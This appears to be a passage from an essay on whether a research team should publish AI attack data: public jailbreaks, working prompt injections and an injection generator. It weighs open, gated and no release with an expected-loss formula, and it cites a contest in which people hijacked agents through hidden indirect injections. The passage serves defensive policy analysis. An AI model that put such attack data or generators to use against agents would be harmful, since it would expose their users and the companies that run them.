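Defenders need time to adopt a dataset, while attackers can use it at once. If adoption takes *t* months out of *T*, the success rate falls by an average of *d*(1 - *t*/*T*) over the period, and this replaces *d* in the formula. With a *d* of 20% and a delay of three months in a year, the average fall is 15%, and the tolerable rise in attempts drops from 25% to about 17.6%.

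A team should choose the period before it looks at the results, because the period affects them. With the same *d* and the same three-month delay, the tolerable rise is 11% over six months and 22% over three years. The formula also holds only if the extra attempts are spread evenly over the period. If attempts rise by 15% throughout the year, the multiplier is 0.98. If the same extra attempts all come in the first three months, before anyone has adopted the data, the multiplier is 1.00 and the benefit disappears.

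The team also has some control over the delay. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, point out that the protected period before disclosure affects how quickly and how well a vendor fixes a flaw. If a team extends an embargo to give companies more time, the companies may take longer to produce a fix.

A gate adds two inputs, the share *g* of the defensive gain it keeps and the share *h* of the uplift it lets through, which makes the multiplier (1 + *ha*)(1 - *gd*). If *a* is 30%, *d* is 20%, *g* is 80% and *h* is 10%, then ignoring delay, the multiplier is 1.04 for open release, about 0.87 for gated release and 1 for no release. Gated release has clearly the lowest multiplier here because the gate stops most of the attackers and few of the defenders, which real gates may not manage.

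Shapiro and Siegel's *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010) gives a reason to doubt a high *g*. They studied when a government should release information that terrorists could use, and expected selective sharing to achieve much less than full openness when officials can't tell which experts need the information. They were more hopeful about information on a known target, because the government can give it directly to the target's owner. The Larkfield team's injections work on four known products, so 80% is plausible for them. That figure would be optimistic for a general collection of jailbreaks, which thousands of unknown developers might use.

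### Earlier models of disclosure

The closest published rule is in Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. He considers a researcher who is the first to find a software flaw. Disclosing it brings a patch but also public attacks, which do damage *C*pub. Staying silent does no damage unless an attacker finds the same flaw. If one does, secret attacks do damage *C*priv until the flaw becomes public, and then the public attacks follow anyway. If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected damage only if *p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) is greater than *C*pub. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* has to be above 80%.

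Rescorla's data, which ended in 2003, were consistent with a supply of flaws so large that two people would rarely find the same one. He found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile, though he described his data as in bad shape. The simultaneous reports of the PHP problem suggest that rediscovery is much more likely now that language models search for flaws. Rescorla also noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. Companies that run AI assistants can do this easily because the defences are on their own servers.

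Shapiro and Siegel's model is more favourable to openness. In it, releasing information about a target can reduce expected losses if defences improve enough, even though more attackers learn of the target. The government should release the information if the chance that terrorists already have it is above some threshold, which is lower when release does more for defence. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a compatible result for software, where disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort.

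Rescorla differs from Shapiro and Siegel mainly over what defenders learn. Rescorla counts only the repair of the flaw in question, while Shapiro and Siegel allow for outside analysts who use released information to find other weaknesses or cheaper defences. Which view fits an attack dataset depends on whether training on it helps detectors catch attacks that aren't in it. If it doesn't, *d* will be small and Rescorla's pessimism is about right.

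### Inputs for the three cases

The three cases are a collection of jailbreaks that are already public, the Larkfield team's 3,000 working prompt injections, and the generator that produced those injections. Each case covers 12 months, and a multiplier below 1 means that release lowers the expected loss.

| | Public jailbreaks | Working injections | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in attempts after open release (*a*) | 1% | 30% | 60% |
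| Fall in success rate once defenders adopt it (*d*) | 3% | 20% | 25% |
| Months to adopt it (*t*) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Defensive gain that a gate keeps (*g*) | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Uplift that a gate lets through (*h*) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Multiplier, open release** | 0.985 | 1.105 | 1.400 |
| **Multiplier, gated release** | 0.989 | 0.906 | 0.967 |

### Jailbreaks that are already public

Suppose the team gathers 5,000 jailbreaks from public websites and removes the duplicates. Attackers gain only a little convenience, so *a* is 1%. More material also doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Mosk found that the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number that attackers exploited didn't change significantly, which may be because attackers already had more than they could use.

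Detector makers have probably trained on many of these jailbreaks, so *d* is small too. Open release is slightly better than gated access, which would exclude small developers while keeping very little from attackers.

The effect on *a* of labelling which jailbreaks still work is the input most likely to change this decision. If the labels raise *a* to 4%, the multiplier for open release becomes 1.014. Even if they also raise *d* from 3% to 4%, it only falls to 1.005. The team could publish the texts and restrict access to the labels.

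These multipliers are all within 2% of 1, and the inputs aren't nearly accurate enough to support such fine distinctions. Publishing the unlabelled texts probably has almost no effect on security, so the ordinary benefits of sharing data are reason enough to publish them.

### Prompt injections that still work

The fresh injections are much more useful to both attackers and defenders. With the inputs in the table, publishing the injections immediately raises the expected loss by about 10%, while a gated release lowers it by about 9%. The next table varies one input at a time to show what would make open release worthwhile.

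| Input changed | Low value | Multiplier, open release | High value | Multiplier, open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in attempts (*a*) | 10% | 0.94 | 60% | 1.36 |
| Fall in success rate (*d*) | 40% | 0.91 | 10% | 1.20 |
| Months to adopt (*t*) | 0 | 1.04 | 6 | 1.17 |

Open release increases the loss even if defenders adopt the data instantly. For release to reduce the loss, either *a* has to fall below about 18% or *d* has to rise above about 31%. The team can do more about *a*, because it can give companies time to block the injections before it publishes them.

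Suppose the team shares the injections privately for three months and then publishes them. The multiplier is 1.03 during those months, because attackers gain some uplift despite the gate and nobody has adopted the data yet. The companies inside the gate then have their defences ready, and everyone else has theirs three months later. Publishing after three months leads to a lower loss than keeping the gate all year only if the remaining uplift is below about 6%. The team's retests in March will therefore matter more than any estimate it makes in January. If most of the injections still work, it should keep the gate.

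The organisers of a prompt injection contest made a real decision of this kind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked across several model families.

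The organisers published the testing software and only 95 of the attacks, which had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but not on any of the closed models. Participating AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States received everything. Others can ask the organisers to run the main benchmark for them.

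This looks like a good way to get a high *g* with a low *h*. It probably helped that staff from several of the companies and both institutes were co-authors, so the organisers didn't have to find the right recipients or persuade them to reply. The Larkfield team has no such contacts. The 95 public attacks also carry some risk for people who run Qwen, and perhaps for users of other open-weight models.

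A team shouldn't put the contest's success rates into the formula as if they came from real attacks. The participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this type.

### The generator

The generator gets a higher *a* and *d* than the injections because attackers and defenders can keep using it to write new ones, but many defenders would need six months to set it up. Open release then raises the expected loss by 40%. *d* would have to be 75% to reverse that result, or 37.5% if there were no delay.

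Open release would still increase the loss if the generator were only slightly better than models anyone can download, because *d* would fall along with *a*. If both were a tenth as large, the harm would be smaller, but the multiplier would still be about 1.05. To justify open release, the team would need evidence that the generator helps defenders much more than it helps attackers.

The case for gated release depends mostly on *h*. One leak can give everyone the weights, so *h* is roughly the chance of a leak soon after release. With ten recipients who each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, it is about 10%, as in the table. The multiplier stays below 1 until *h* reaches 16%, which allows at most 17 such recipients. A limit of perhaps 40 approved users suits a file of injections but would be too high for the generator.

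The team could also keep the weights private and run the generator against companies' products at their request. If this preserved 60% of the defensive gain and let through 1% of the uplift, the multiplier would be 0.93. That is better than giving out the weights, although somebody would have to pay for the computing and the staff.

### Where expected loss misleads

An average over many ordinary attacks can hide the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose prompt injections cost $10 million a year and a release multiplies that by 0.9, saving $1 million. If the release also adds a one in 10,000 chance of a $20 billion disaster, the expected cost of that disaster is $2 million, twice the saving, and no trial could measure so small a chance. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Benjamin Franz made a similar objection to Rescorla's paper, arguing that one major exploit may cost as much as thousands or even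 millions of smaller ones. The formula is therefore unsuitable for toxin sequences, or for jailbreaks that give real help with weapons.

The formula treats *d* as constant once defenders have adopted the data, but attackers will look for ways around the new detectors. If *d* starts at 20% and halves every six months, it averages about 11% over the first year, even if defenders adopt the data immediately. The tolerable rise in attempts then falls from 25% to 12%. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) examines a related problem in software security, where defenders who compare patching rules by replaying past attacks can rank them wrongly, because attackers respond to the rule in use.

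Attackers may also move to other targets, as Shapiro and Siegel's model allows. If the four companies block the injections and half of the prevented attacks succeed against smaller assistants instead, a *d* of 20% for those companies is only 10% across all users. A team that measures success rates only on the products of the companies it warned will miss this.

**Benefits other than security.** Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that openness also makes it easier to hold laboratories accountable for the safety of their projects. A team can roughly estimate the value of some research benefits. With yearly losses of $10 million, the multiplier of 1.005 for labelled jailbreaks means $50,000 of extra harm. If the dataset saved 100 research groups a week's work each, at $2,000 a week, the benefit would be $200,000. But the researchers would get the benefit and other people would suffer the attacks, so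 a benefit larger than the harm doesn't by itself justify release.

The number of extra attacks, which nobody has measured, is probably the weakest input. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

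Better records might not help much. Mosk had data on every publicly disclosed software flaw and catalogues of those that attackers had exploited, but could establish only that attacks on the Glasswing firms hadn't doubled. A moderate rise could have gone unnoticed, and the break-even point for the Larkfield team's injections is a rise of only 18%. Prompt injections have no comparable catalogue. Many victims may never report one, because a successful injection can leave no sign in the agent's final answer. Most of the contest's scenarios required attacks to be hidden in this way.

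The formula can still help the team decide when *a* is very uncertain. Suppose the team thinks publishing its injections could raise attempts by anywhere from 5% to 60%. Open release might then reduce the loss or greatly increase it. With the table's other inputs, a gated release reduces the loss across the whole range, and would do so until *a* reached about 136%. The team can therefore choose gated release without knowing *a* precisely, but it needs to know how well its gate works.
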